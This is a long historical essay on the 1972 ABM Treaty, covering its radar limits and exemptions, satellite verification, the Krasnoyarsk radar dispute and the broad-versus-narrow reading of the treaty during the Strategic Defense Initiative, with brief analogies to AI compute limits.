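In July 1971 the Americans wanted to require mutual consent for every new large phased-array radar. The Soviets later suggested a ceiling based on the smallest modern radar that each country had at its own ABM sites. Garthoff objected that this was vague and might allow the Soviets more powerful radars than the Americans. The two sides eventually settled on a numerical limit. In Agreed Statement F they agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million, apart from some exceptions. A radar's potential was defined as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. The limit was the agreed potential of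 the smaller of the two large radars at Grand Forks.

Power and area both matter because a more powerful radar produces stronger echoes and a larger antenna collects more of each echo. An antenna measuring 30 metres by 40 has an area of 1,200 square metres, so it reaches the limit at 3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 watts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. A radar that emits 100,000 watts on average reaches it with an antenna of only 30 square metres. In practice, the limit covered almost any phased-array radar the size of a building.

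In May 1972 the Soviets tried to raise the limit on radar potential from three million to 50 million, perhaps under pressure from their military. When a radar has to search a fixed area of sky in a fixed time, its detection range grows with the fourth root of its potential. The proposed limit was about 17 times as high, and the fourth root of 17 is about 2, so a radar could have detected objects about twice as far away or searched about 17 times as much sky at the same range. The Soviets gave way just before the summit.

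The ceiling was a proxy for whether a radar could run a missile defence, which was what the negotiators cared about, much as a limit on training compute would be a proxy for what an AI model can do. It was also easier to write down than to check, because a satellite photograph shows the size of an antenna but analysts have to estimate its power from the signals it sends out.

The exceptions caused more trouble than the numerical limit. They covered radars at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, early-warning radars, and any radar "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" or for checking compliance. A radar that can track satellites may also be able to track warheads, which pass through outer space in the middle of their flight. Whether a radar qualified for the space-tracking exemption depended on its purpose, which cannot be determined from a photograph. In the 1980s the Soviets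 would claim this exemption for a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Americans also had reasons to want generous exceptions, and Rogers assured the Senate that the limit would not affect any non-ABM radar the United States was planning.

The negotiators found a better rule for early-warning radars. Under Article VI, each country could build new ones only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles, but it cannot track them once they pass overhead toward targets in the interior. It is also easier to attack than one deep inland. Other countries can use satellites to check a radar's location and direction without knowing what its owner intends to do with it.

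Existing radars were exempt, including the Soviet early-warning radars that the Americans called Hen House. These could track warheads at great distances, so the American delegation had warned in 1970 that it would object if the Soviets surrounded them with more anti-aircraft missiles.

### Mobile systems and converted weapons

In Article V, the two governments agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. They did so because a limit of 100 launchers in one place would mean little if the launchers could be moved. Mobile launchers would also be harder to count, and weapons in orbit would pass over the whole country whatever their owners intended. The ban did not cover laboratory research, which neither side could have monitored from outside. In practice, the Americans took "development" to begin when a prototype was ready for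 field testing.

Article V also barred both sides from developing launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded quickly, and Agreed Statement E extended the ban to interceptors carrying more than one independently guided warhead. Without these bans, 100 launchers might have stopped several hundred warheads. Both sides could still improve fixed, land-based equipment and test it at recognised ranges, with up to 15 launchers. The Americans named their two ranges, in New Mexico and on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The Soviets would not formally name theirs, in Kazakhstan, and said only that the Americans already had the means to identify it.

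Anti-aircraft missiles were harder to deal with, and the Soviet Union had thousands of them. In Article VI each side promised not to give such missiles, or their launchers and radars, the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The first promise was difficult to verify because a missile's abilities depend largely on its electronics. The second was easier to verify because each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance.

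The treaty does not define "tested in an ABM mode", so on 7 April 1972 the American delegation explained how it understood the phrase. A launcher would count as tested in this mode if it had fired an ABM interceptor. A missile would count if it had been flown against a target that moved like a strategic missile, or to an altitude inconsistent with shooting down aircraft. A radar would count if it had taken measurements of such a target during re-entry. A missile or radar would also count if it had been tested together with ABM equipment at the same test range.

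These criteria work because a commander would be reckless to rely on a defence never tested against anything like a warhead. But a country can learn something from tests that stay just inside the rules, and tests carried out before the treaty did not count. The explanation was also a unilateral American statement. The two governments did not negotiate a common interpretation until 1978.

### Checking, complaining and leaving

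Neither country could send inspectors to the other. Under Article XII, each relied on its "national technical means", the treaty's term for satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's, and Rogers gave interference with an orbiting satellite as an example of what the article prohibited. Each also promised not to hide things deliberately, but neither had to change the way it already built things, so work normally done under a roof could stay there.

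Partly because the treaty had no inspectors, the negotiators mostly limited things that one country can observe from outside another, such as fixed launchers, large radars and flight tests. They had to accept ambiguity where a limit depended on something less visible, such as the purpose of a radar or the hidden abilities of an anti-aircraft missile.

The negotiators expected disputes and created the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that would discuss them in private. Either side could ask there about anything suspicious, and the other could volunteer an explanation. The Commission could also agree on how to dismantle banned equipment and consider amendments. It had no power to compel an answer or punish a violation, but it was useful for filling gaps in the treaty. In 1978, for instance, it agreed that either country could open new test ranges as long as it gave notice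 and the ranges did not contribute to a nationwide defence.

The treaty had no expiry date, but Article XV let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to say what the events were, but nobody else had to agree. Even so, a country that left openly would still need years to build the radars for a nationwide defence, and its rival could use those years to respond. The Nixon administration treated the right to leave as a selling point. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, argued that the United States could withdraw if its retaliatory forces came under threat, and would meanwhile have gained time to develop a better defence for its missile silos.

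### What happened to the missiles

On the day they signed the treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including some it was still building. The limits for submarine missile launchers started at 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, and could rise to 710 and 950 if each side retired older launchers in exchange. The Soviets also could not add launchers for very large missiles, and neither side could enlarge its silos by more than 10% to 15%.

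Beyond that, as NATO (1973) observed, the agreement did little to limit the quality of missiles and nothing to limit bombers or cruise missiles. It also left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, which suited Washington. *Special SALT BriefNotes* admitted that MIRVs were the only offensive programme the United States had under way, and that it did not intend to build more land-based missiles. Some American agencies had wanted to ban MIRVs in 1969, but Kissinger had told Nixon that a ban would leave too few warheads for retaliation. According to Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, the two men gambled that MIRVs would restore American nuclear superiority, and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would catch up.

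*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that by the mid-1970s the American ICBM force carried about 2,200 warheads, roughly two for each of its 1,054 launchers. The Soviets deployed their first MIRVed missile in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Soviet missiles were larger, and the Soviets eventually overtook the Americans in land-based forces.

The Soviet total for all strategic weapons rose steeply. Without MIRVs, the 2,358 Soviet launchers allowed at the start of the Interim Agreement could have hit at most 2,358 separate targets. In December 1980 a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had about 8,500 strategic warheads and the United States about 9,000 (Hansard, 1980). Those figures include bombs on aircraft and assume that every missile carried its maximum load. Other estimates put the Soviet total nearer 7,000, which would still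 be about three times the 1972 figure for missiles.

Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* counts all nuclear weapons, including short-range ones that neither agreement covered. By that count, the Soviet stockpile doubled from 19,235 in 1975 to 38,582 in 1985, while the American stockpile fell from 27,519 to 23,368.

This growth is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the treaty. In its preamble the two governments called limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". McNamara had ordered Minuteman III partly to get through a Soviet defence. The treaty ruled out that defence, but the Americans kept deploying the missile. MIRVs were also a cheap way to hit more targets, including the other side's silos, and that reason for having them remained after the treaty. Defences may well drive an arms race, but removing them was not enough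 to stop this one.

Supporters of the treaty answer that the buildup would have been worse without it. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, later recalled that the American government had once considered deploying 40,000 to 50,000 warheads to overcome Soviet defences. American intelligence reportedly predicted that, without a treaty, the Soviets would have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980. Neither number is strong evidence, since American planners had overestimated Soviet defences before. Both countries' programmes had also run into trouble before the treaty, so there would probably have been some restraint anyway. But the treaty did mean that neither government had to treat each of the other's new radars as the possible start of a nationwide defence.

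In the worked example's formula, *N*(1 − *k*) − *D*, the treaty limited *D*, the number of warheads a defence could stop, to about 100. It did not limit *N*, the number of warheads on each side, which grew substantially. A country with 8,500 warheads could lose 90% of them and still land about 750, so retaliation against cities became more certain than ever.

But MIRVs could also raise *k*, the share of an arsenal that a first strike could destroy. Each attacking missile could now hit several silos, so land-based missiles became more vulnerable, though submarine-based ones did not.

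On 9 May 1972 Smith stated formally that the next round of talks should reduce threats to both sides' retaliatory forces. He said that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests and would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty. The deadline passed in 1977 without an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979, but it restricted MIRVs only moderately and the Senate never approved it.

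## 1983 to 1989: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the detection of cheating

While the missile talks went on, the two governments raised doubts about each other's compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, told senators in September 1979 that it had been an effective place to raise and settle such doubts. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) prints his testimony and a State Department account of each side's complaints.

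### Complaints in private

In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that a radar belonging to the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking ballistic missiles as they fell towards a test range. This could have been a first step in turning the SA-5 into an ABM system, or the Soviets could have been using a precise radar to measure their own missile tests, which the treaty allowed. When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets denied having tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. The tracking stopped a short time later, as the Americans had wanted, though they never learned what the radar had been doing.

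Some suspicions turned out to be unfounded. In 1973 the Americans noticed new silos that looked like a breach of the freeze on missile launchers. The Soviets said they were control centres for launching missiles, and by 1977 American intelligence agreed. The press accused the Soviets of blinding American satellites with lasers, but analysts traced the incidents to fires along broken gas pipelines. There were also real lapses, as in early 1976, when the Soviets fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted it before the Americans could complain, and agreed to keep any more replacement submarines from starting sea trials until they had caught up.

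The Soviets also complained that the Americans were blocking their satellites' view of Minuteman silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which crews put up to keep the weather off while they worked. The Americans denied hiding anything, but they cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Graybeal thought the complaint about the shelters was the only legitimate one the Soviets made. In 1978 the Soviets asked whether new American early-warning radars, called PAVE PAWS, could form the base of a nationwide defence. The Americans answered with technical information, and the Soviets took note of it.

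In most of these cases the accused government could fix the problem cheaply, by switching off a radar or using a smaller shelter. The Commission had not yet faced a large, expensive building in a place where the treaty prohibited it.

Graybeal also told the senators that he did not believe the Soviets would sign an agreement they would have to break to reach their military goals. That same month, the Soviet government approved a plan that would break the ABM Treaty.

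### The discovery

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a Soviet plan of September 1979 for a network of early-warning radars. The Soviets were already building two large phased-array radars of a new type, at Pechora in the north and in Azerbaijan. The plan added several more, including one in central Siberia near Yeniseysk, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. Americans called it the Krasnoyarsk radar, or Abalakovo, after a nearby town.

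American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar in satellite images in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's secret report *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (January 1984) describes a transmitter 37 metres high and, 840 metres away, a receiver that would probably reach 86 metres. Workers had already fitted equipment to three-quarters of the transmitter's face when the analysts found the site. The analysts estimated when construction had begun by comparing the site with earlier radars of the same type. The Pechora transmitter had reached a similar stage after about two and a half years, and another at Sary-Shagan, in Kazakhstan, after about two, so work near Krasnoyarsk had probably started around 1981.

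The limits on large radars were meant to give years of warning, and the Americans found this one early enough to get it, although they had missed a very large building for two years while looking for such buildings. The analysts thought its exterior could be finished by 1986, and Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* put completion of the whole radar at 1988 or 1989. The Americans therefore had about five years' notice of a working radar, and longer before it could guide a nationwide defence, which would also need thousands of interceptors. It is less clear whether anyone could get that much notice of a hidden AI project.

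### What the photographs could prove

A phased-array radar works best in roughly the direction its antenna faces, so the antenna's tilt is a clue to the radar's purpose. The analysts could measure that tilt from the images.

| Soviet radars | Tilt of the antenna |
|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 20° |
| Other early-warning radars | 20° |
| Radars directing the defence of Moscow | 25° |
| Radar for guiding Moscow's interceptors | 30° |
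| Satellite-tracking radars | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination |

An older early-warning radar tilted at 20° could follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65° above it. Satellites can pass overhead, so the Soviets used several antennas at different angles to track them across the whole sky. The National Photographic Interpretation Center concluded that the new radar was for early warning. Its measured tilt was much better evidence against satellite tracking than against missile defence, because the tilt of the radars that directed Moscow's defence differed by only five degrees.

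As an early-warning radar, the Krasnoyarsk radar would have violated Article VI, which allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, which lay to the south, and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed large radars for that purpose anywhere. By 1988 the Americans had a detailed rebuttal, which appears in their delegation's instructions, *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series. The Americans argued that the radar would see satellites in medium and high orbits only occasionally, and that the Soviets had other radars better suited to the job. It could not watch Soviet spacecraft reach orbit or land, or follow the first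 orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. It did, however, cover the main gap in the Soviet warning network.

The Soviets pointed out that the direction of the beam could differ from the direction of the antenna, which is true of any phased-array radar. The Americans answered that the antenna was still best suited to watching the horizon. The American argument was stronger, but it inferred the radar's purpose from its design, and the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking satellites was not wholly false. Podvig writes that the Soviets had planned since 1972 to use their early-warning radars to track satellites as well. Tracking objects in space was also the secondary purpose of PAVE PAWS, as the Americans had told the Soviets. An exemption for satellite-tracking radars is hard to enforce when nearly every large early-warning radar can track satellites.

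A government could therefore evade the rule on location by claiming that a radar was not for early warning. The Americans did not think technical measurements would help. When the Soviets proposed classifying radars by their characteristics, Washington told its delegates to reply that features visible to satellites could not reliably distinguish an ABM radar from an early-warning one. The Americans had to judge a radar by its place in the wider system.

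A second, smaller case shows how much easier it is to apply a rule that ignores purpose. The Soviets moved two types of radar, called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop in the West, from their ABM test range to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. They had tested both types in an ABM mode, and a 1978 understanding barred both countries from deploying such radars outside permitted sites for any purpose. The Americans saw the radars from space, visited by invitation in December 1987, and said that nothing they saw changed their minds. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, told the Soviets that only the radars' location mattered.

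### What the radar was for

Many American critics of Reagan's arms control policies agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. American officials disagreed about why the Soviets had built it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said that such radars "constitute the foundation" for any defence of a whole country, as Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* called it a possible "battle manager" that would direct interceptors for much of Soviet Asia.

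*Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) described a classified 1984 CIA report which concluded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was not an ABM radar. It pointed the wrong way to track American ICBMs, and it had one face, while Soviet ABM radars had four. It would also operate at a frequency that made it vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions.

That last point is the blackout problem that had troubled the designers of Spartan. Podvig gives the wavelength of this type of radar as 1.5 to 2 metres, while the radars that served the Moscow defence used about 10 centimetres or less. The signal loss in a blackout region, measured in decibels, rises roughly with the square of the wavelength. A wavelength at least 15 times as long would therefore make the loss at least 200 times as great, which is a serious weakness in a radar that has to keep working while nuclear weapons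 explode in front of it.

Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, added in written answers to Congress that such radars were large, fixed and open to direct attack. A defence that depended on a few of them might not be worth having. But Gates said analysts disagreed about how suitable the radar was, and the CIA still worried about a nationwide Soviet defence. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin said the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that guided interceptors, though this did not mean that the Soviets intended to build such a defence.

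In 1986 the CIA gave a more ordinary explanation in a report, *The Krasnoyarsk Radar*. As Hoffman (2010) summarises it in *The Glasnost tours*, the radar was meant to complete the early-warning network, and the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. Hoffman thinks the CIA was right, but the report stayed classified until 2000.

Later Russian accounts indicate that cost decided the choice of the inland site. A site that complied with the treaty, such as Norilsk in the far north, had terrible weather and no infrastructure to support construction, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). It quotes Savel'yev and Detinov's history of Soviet arms control decisions, which says that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff swayed the decision towards the inland site. The Soviets could use satellite tracking as a public excuse. The Los Angeles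 Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* pointed out that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same work legally, so the Soviets seem to have broken the treaty for convenience.

Closing the north-eastern gap in Soviet early-warning coverage would have had little military value. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap were Trident C-4s, fired from submarines in the Pacific. These could not reliably destroy hardened targets such as silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a disarming first strike. The lack of warning from that direction therefore did not seriously threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate.

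The radar did not threaten American retaliation either, since a radar without interceptors cannot stop warheads. The Pentagon's worry makes more sense if it was about time. If the Soviets had finished several inland radars under one excuse or another, they could later have added interceptors much faster than the negotiators of 1972 had assumed. American officials also listed other Soviet activities that together looked suspicious, including tests of modern anti-aircraft missiles and launchers that reloaded in much less than a day. The 1988 instructions still said only that the Soviets "may be preparing" a nationwide defence. No such defence ever appeared, and the evidence now available fits the CIA's explanation better.

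At least one Soviet official acknowledged the violation internally. In a note to his superiors on 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced into the country (Katayev 1986). He added that the Soviets had given the Americans numerous explanations involving the control of space, and that the Americans disputed them. His superiors went on offering much the same explanations for nearly three more years.

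### Soviet complaints about American radars

The Soviets answered every American complaint about Krasnoyarsk by saying that the Americans were doing the same thing. Their best case was the American radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England. Before 1972, the United States had early-warning radars that were not phased-array at both sites. In the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased-array radars whose potential was far above three million watt-square meters. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, said in September 1988 that the Americans could legally have built these in Connecticut or Washington, but not in Greenland or England.

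The Americans argued in their defence that Article VI restricted only early-warning radars deployed "in the future". They said existing sites were exempt and, since the treaty did not forbid modernising them, a new radar could replace an old one at the same site. They added that the Soviets claimed the same right to replace their ageing radars.

The American reading is defensible, but it is not the only natural one. Under it, the 1972 exemption covers a site permanently, whatever is built there later, but the treaty contains no such provision. The Soviet complaint is weaker given the rule's purpose. The negotiators wanted to keep powerful radars out of the interior, and Greenland is far from the American interior. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, made a similar point, according to the Office of the Historian.

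The Soviets also objected to two new early-warning radars in Texas and Georgia because they covered much of the United States. Each radar of this type could cover 240 degrees, so on a straight coastline 180 degrees would face the sea and 60 would face land. Time called the complaint weak because the radars stood on the periphery, as the treaty required. The treaty set no limit on how much of the country a radar there could cover.

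By 1988 the two governments no longer handled compliance questions as they had in the 1970s. In 1978 the United States had answered Soviet concerns about its PAVE PAWS radars with technical details. Ten years later, it instructed its delegates to provide no information about the radars. When the Soviets asked to visit the one at Thule, Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say". By then the Soviets had let Americans visit the Krasnoyarsk radar.

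### From discovery to demolition

Soon after finding the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, the Americans asked the Soviets in the Commission to stop building it, as Gertz reported in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration played down the Commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. In January 1984 the White House published a list of alleged Soviet violations, of which the radar was the most serious, but construction continued.

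The first real opening came in September 1987, when Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who thought secrecy was hurting his country, took members of Congress, an American scientist and some journalists to the site. They took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and nobody tried to stop them. The visit was remarkably open, but American intelligence learned little from it. Shultz later said it had confirmed what the Americans already knew, that the Soviets were building a large phased-array radar there. The visitors could learn no more about the radar's purpose than satellites had already shown.

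On 23 October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988. The earlier date is more likely, because the American instructions of August 1988 already mention a moratorium. But they describe the change the Americans could observe as a "slowdown", so some work may have continued.

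The Soviets still hoped to get something in return for giving up the radar. A November 1987 memo, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, countered the American demand for dismantlement by pointing to the new radar at Thule. Hoffman reports that the memo proposed pressing for American concessions and that it was signed by the five officials who handled Soviet arms control policy, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

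Officials in Washington were considering whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which in international law is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end a treaty. In July 1988 Powell told Reagan in a memorandum, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, that his advisers were split. Ending the treaty over the radar would have been awkward. The radar did not yet work and had barely changed the military balance, and without the treaty the Soviets would have been free to build the nationwide defence that the Pentagon feared.

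The two sides met in Geneva that August for the treaty's five-yearly review. Over lunch, Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place, according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. He offered to fit baffles that would restrict the angle of the beam so that the radar could only track objects in space, and to let American inspectors confirm this. His government wanted to use the radar if possible because it had cost so much. A few days later he suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space, and said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it. He asked that, if Moscow gave way, the Americans not "rub its nose in it". The Americans turned down every offer, and the review ended without a joint statement.

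In September Shevardnadze proposed a more ambitious version to Shultz. The radar would become an international centre for space research instead of being destroyed, and scientists from many countries would decide which equipment had to be removed. The Soviets also still had an older offer open, to dismantle the radar if the Americans promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period. In effect, they were asking the Americans to strengthen the treaty in return for Soviet compliance with it.

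Shultz objected that a radar kept for science at the research centre could easily become a warning or ABM radar again. He described the limits on large radars as "a sort of insurance policy" against breakout. Even a half-finished building would shorten the warning time that the limits were meant to provide. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo Nitze and Timbie wrote for Shultz after the meeting, turned this concern into two tests. Any solution had to remove the site's ability to give early warning, and it had to restore the time the Soviets would need to build such a radar there to what the negotiators had expected in 1972. Both antennas and both buildings would therefore have to go, though the power supply could perhaps stay. The United States also formally demanded that the foundations be blown up.

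This is a more demanding standard than stopping the violation, since a country that only halts construction keeps the head start it gained by cheating. Baffles and visiting scientists would have left that head start in place, because the Soviets could have removed the baffles and sent the scientists home.

As leverage, the Americans told the Soviets that they would conclude no new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood, and the Reagan administration passed that position on to President-elect George H. W. Bush, according to another *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to declare a material breach.

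In October 1989, Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was "an open violation" of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman finds this hard to believe, since Shevardnadze had signed the memo about bargaining over the radar two years earlier. Katayev's note predates that memo. Gorbachev's government also wanted better relations with the West and had few reasons left to keep an unfinished radar, so the American refusal to sign new agreements may have been only part of its motivation.

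That same year the Soviets promised to demolish the radar, without getting the American promise to stay in the treaty that they had wanted. The Americans had taken about two years to find the radar and another six to get the Soviets to admit what it was. The gap in radar coverage in the north-east was still open when Russia later inherited it.

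## 1983 to 1993: the dispute over what the treaty allowed

While American officials were demanding that the Soviets demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar, they were also arguing with one another about how much missile defence the treaty let the United States test. The argument concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme Reagan had announced in 1983. The programme was nicknamed Star Wars because many of the weapons it studied would have worked from orbit.

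### Tests that stopped short

SDI's designers, unlike Safeguard's, also wanted to hit missiles in the boost phase, before they released their warheads and decoys. A single hit could then destroy as many as ten warheads. But the defence would have only a few minutes, and most Soviet missiles were deep inside the country, out of reach of ground-based interceptors. The programme therefore studied small rockets on orbiting platforms, as well as lasers and particle beams that could strike from far away.

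Article V's ban on developing or testing ABM systems in space did not matter much at first, because it did not cover laboratory research. As experiments moved out of the laboratory, the Americans designed them to fall just short of a prohibited test. In one, Delta 180, two spacecraft collided in orbit. The United States argued in its August 1988 instructions to its delegates, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, that this was not a test "in an ABM mode", because neither craft followed a missile's trajectory and they collided at a much lower speed than an interceptor and an ICBM would.

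Such restrictions frustrated supporters of SDI. *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation report (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987), listed the limits on the programme. A sensor in space could watch objects in orbit but could not track a ballistic missile for interception. Particle beams for telling warheads from decoys had to stay at low power. An infrared telescope on a Boeing 767 had to perform below the level a real missile defence would require.

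### The broad and narrow readings

In the autumn of 1985 Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who was the State Department's legal adviser, studied whether the treaty prohibited these tests. He took two and a half weeks and consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, who by then worked for Reagan. On 6 October Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced on a television programme that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new physical concepts. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour 1989) reports that this surprised Shultz. Congress and the NATO allies were dismayed. Eight days later Shultz said that the new interpretation was "fully justified" but that SDI would keep to the old one.

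People called Sofaer's interpretation broad and the older one narrow. They disagreed about only one kind of activity:

| Type of ABM system | Development and testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors, launchers and radars, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed at one site |
| Interceptors, launchers and radars, mobile or in space | Banned | Banned |
| New technology, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |
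| New technology, mobile or in space | **Narrow: banned. Broad: allowed** | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |

Sofaer began with the words "currently consisting of" in Article II. He read the list that follows them, of interceptors, launchers and radars, as part of the definition of an ABM system. On that reading, a laser in orbit is not an ABM system because it is not on the list, and Article V does not apply to it. Only Agreed Statement D would apply, and it restricts the deployment of new technology but not its development or testing, so Sofaer concluded that both were legal, even in space.

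Supporters of the narrow reading thought the list only described the equipment of 1972. On their reading, an ABM system is anything designed to stop strategic missiles, and Article V bans developing or testing any such system in space. Statement D then matters mainly for new devices at fixed sites on land, which Article V does not cover.

### Which reading fits the text

Holmes and Weinrod thought Statement D settled the dispute in Sofaer's favour. They argued that the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about new technology if the main articles already covered it. They added that the negotiators had banned development and testing by name in Article V and could easily have done so again in Statement D.

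Both points have good answers. The negotiators agreed on Statement D before they had finished Article III, so at the time nothing else clearly stopped either country from deploying lasers at its permitted sites. And Statement D begins by referring to the limits in Article III, which concern fixed sites on land. Both readings allow testing at such sites, so a ban on testing would have been out of place.

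Harbour points out that Statement D also counts against Sofaer, because it uses the term "ABM systems" for future inventions based on other physical principles. That makes no sense if the term covers only interceptors, launchers and radars. The word "currently" would also have been unnecessary if that list were complete.

The broad reading also fits badly with the treaty's purpose. It would have let either country prepare for a breakout by putting any number of lasers in orbit and calling them tests. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, concludes that this reading would have destroyed the treaty, not just altered it. The narrow reading is better, but readers have to combine several provisions to reach it, when the negotiators could have stated it in one sentence.

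The broad reading might not have applied to the weapon that SDI's managers hoped to deploy first, a small orbiting rocket that would destroy missiles by colliding with them. Harbour counts it as an interceptor, and the treaty bans interceptors from space under either reading. Holmes and Weinrod replied that a rocket with infrared guidance and no nuclear warhead was so unlike the interceptors of 1972 that it worked on other physical principles. The treaty has no test for when an improved interceptor becomes a new kind of weapon.

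### What the two governments had said

The American notes of the negotiations mostly support the narrow reading. In September 1971 Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, proposed replacing a list that ended in "other devices" with a general reference to ABM systems and their components. Sidney Graybeal asked whether this meant "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have meant only better versions of existing equipment, such as faster interceptors. But Graybeal told senators in 1988 that he had no doubt Karpov understood the question.

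Sofaer's best evidence was that the Soviets had objected for months to banning unknown weapons, but the ban they objected to was on deploying such weapons at fixed sites. The lasers of 1971 needed huge ground installations, and few people expected to see one in orbit soon. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and Sofaer's main opponent, acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

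Nearly all the Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected the broad reading. In March 1987 eight of them, including Gerard Smith, Garthoff and Harold Brown, signed a letter saying that the treaty banned testing any ABM system in space, whatever its technology. Nitze was the exception, though he had publicly defended the narrow reading as recently as May 1985. Even William Sims, the lawyer who compiled the negotiating record for Sofaer, thought the record made a "compelling" case for the narrow reading.

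In international law, the way countries apply a treaty after signing it carries more weight than notes of the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept to the narrow reading, but this is weak evidence because neither had a space laser ready to test. Their statements are better evidence. From 1979 to 1985, American presidents sent Congress annual reports that applied the ban on space-based systems to new technologies, and Sofaer conceded that American diplomats had taken the same position with the Soviets since 1973.

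The Soviets said less before 1983, and their later statements are suspect because they wanted to stop SDI. However, in 1976 Karpov told an American negotiator that the word "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because the treaty had no expiry date, which suggests he expected the definition to cover later inventions. Supporters of the broad reading cited Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defence minister, who said in 1972 that the treaty put no limits on research and experimental work. But Grechko did not mention space or new technologies, and both readings allow much experimental work on land.

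### The Senate's version

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The dispute therefore raised the constitutional question of whether a later president could interpret the treaty in a way that the Senate had not been told about.

In 1972 a senator asked Defence Secretary Laird about using lasers to destroy missiles in their boost phase. Laird answered in writing that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based ABM systems but did not restrict developing lasers for fixed land-based systems. Senator James Buckley cast one of the two votes against the treaty, partly because it would prohibit testing a laser in space.

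Holmes and Weinrod pointed instead to Rogers's letter submitting the treaty, which said that neither side could *deploy* a system made of new components and did not mention testing. That omission fits either reading, since the narrow one also allows some testing of new technology on land. Sofaer's early studies left out Laird's answer, which fits only the narrow reading.

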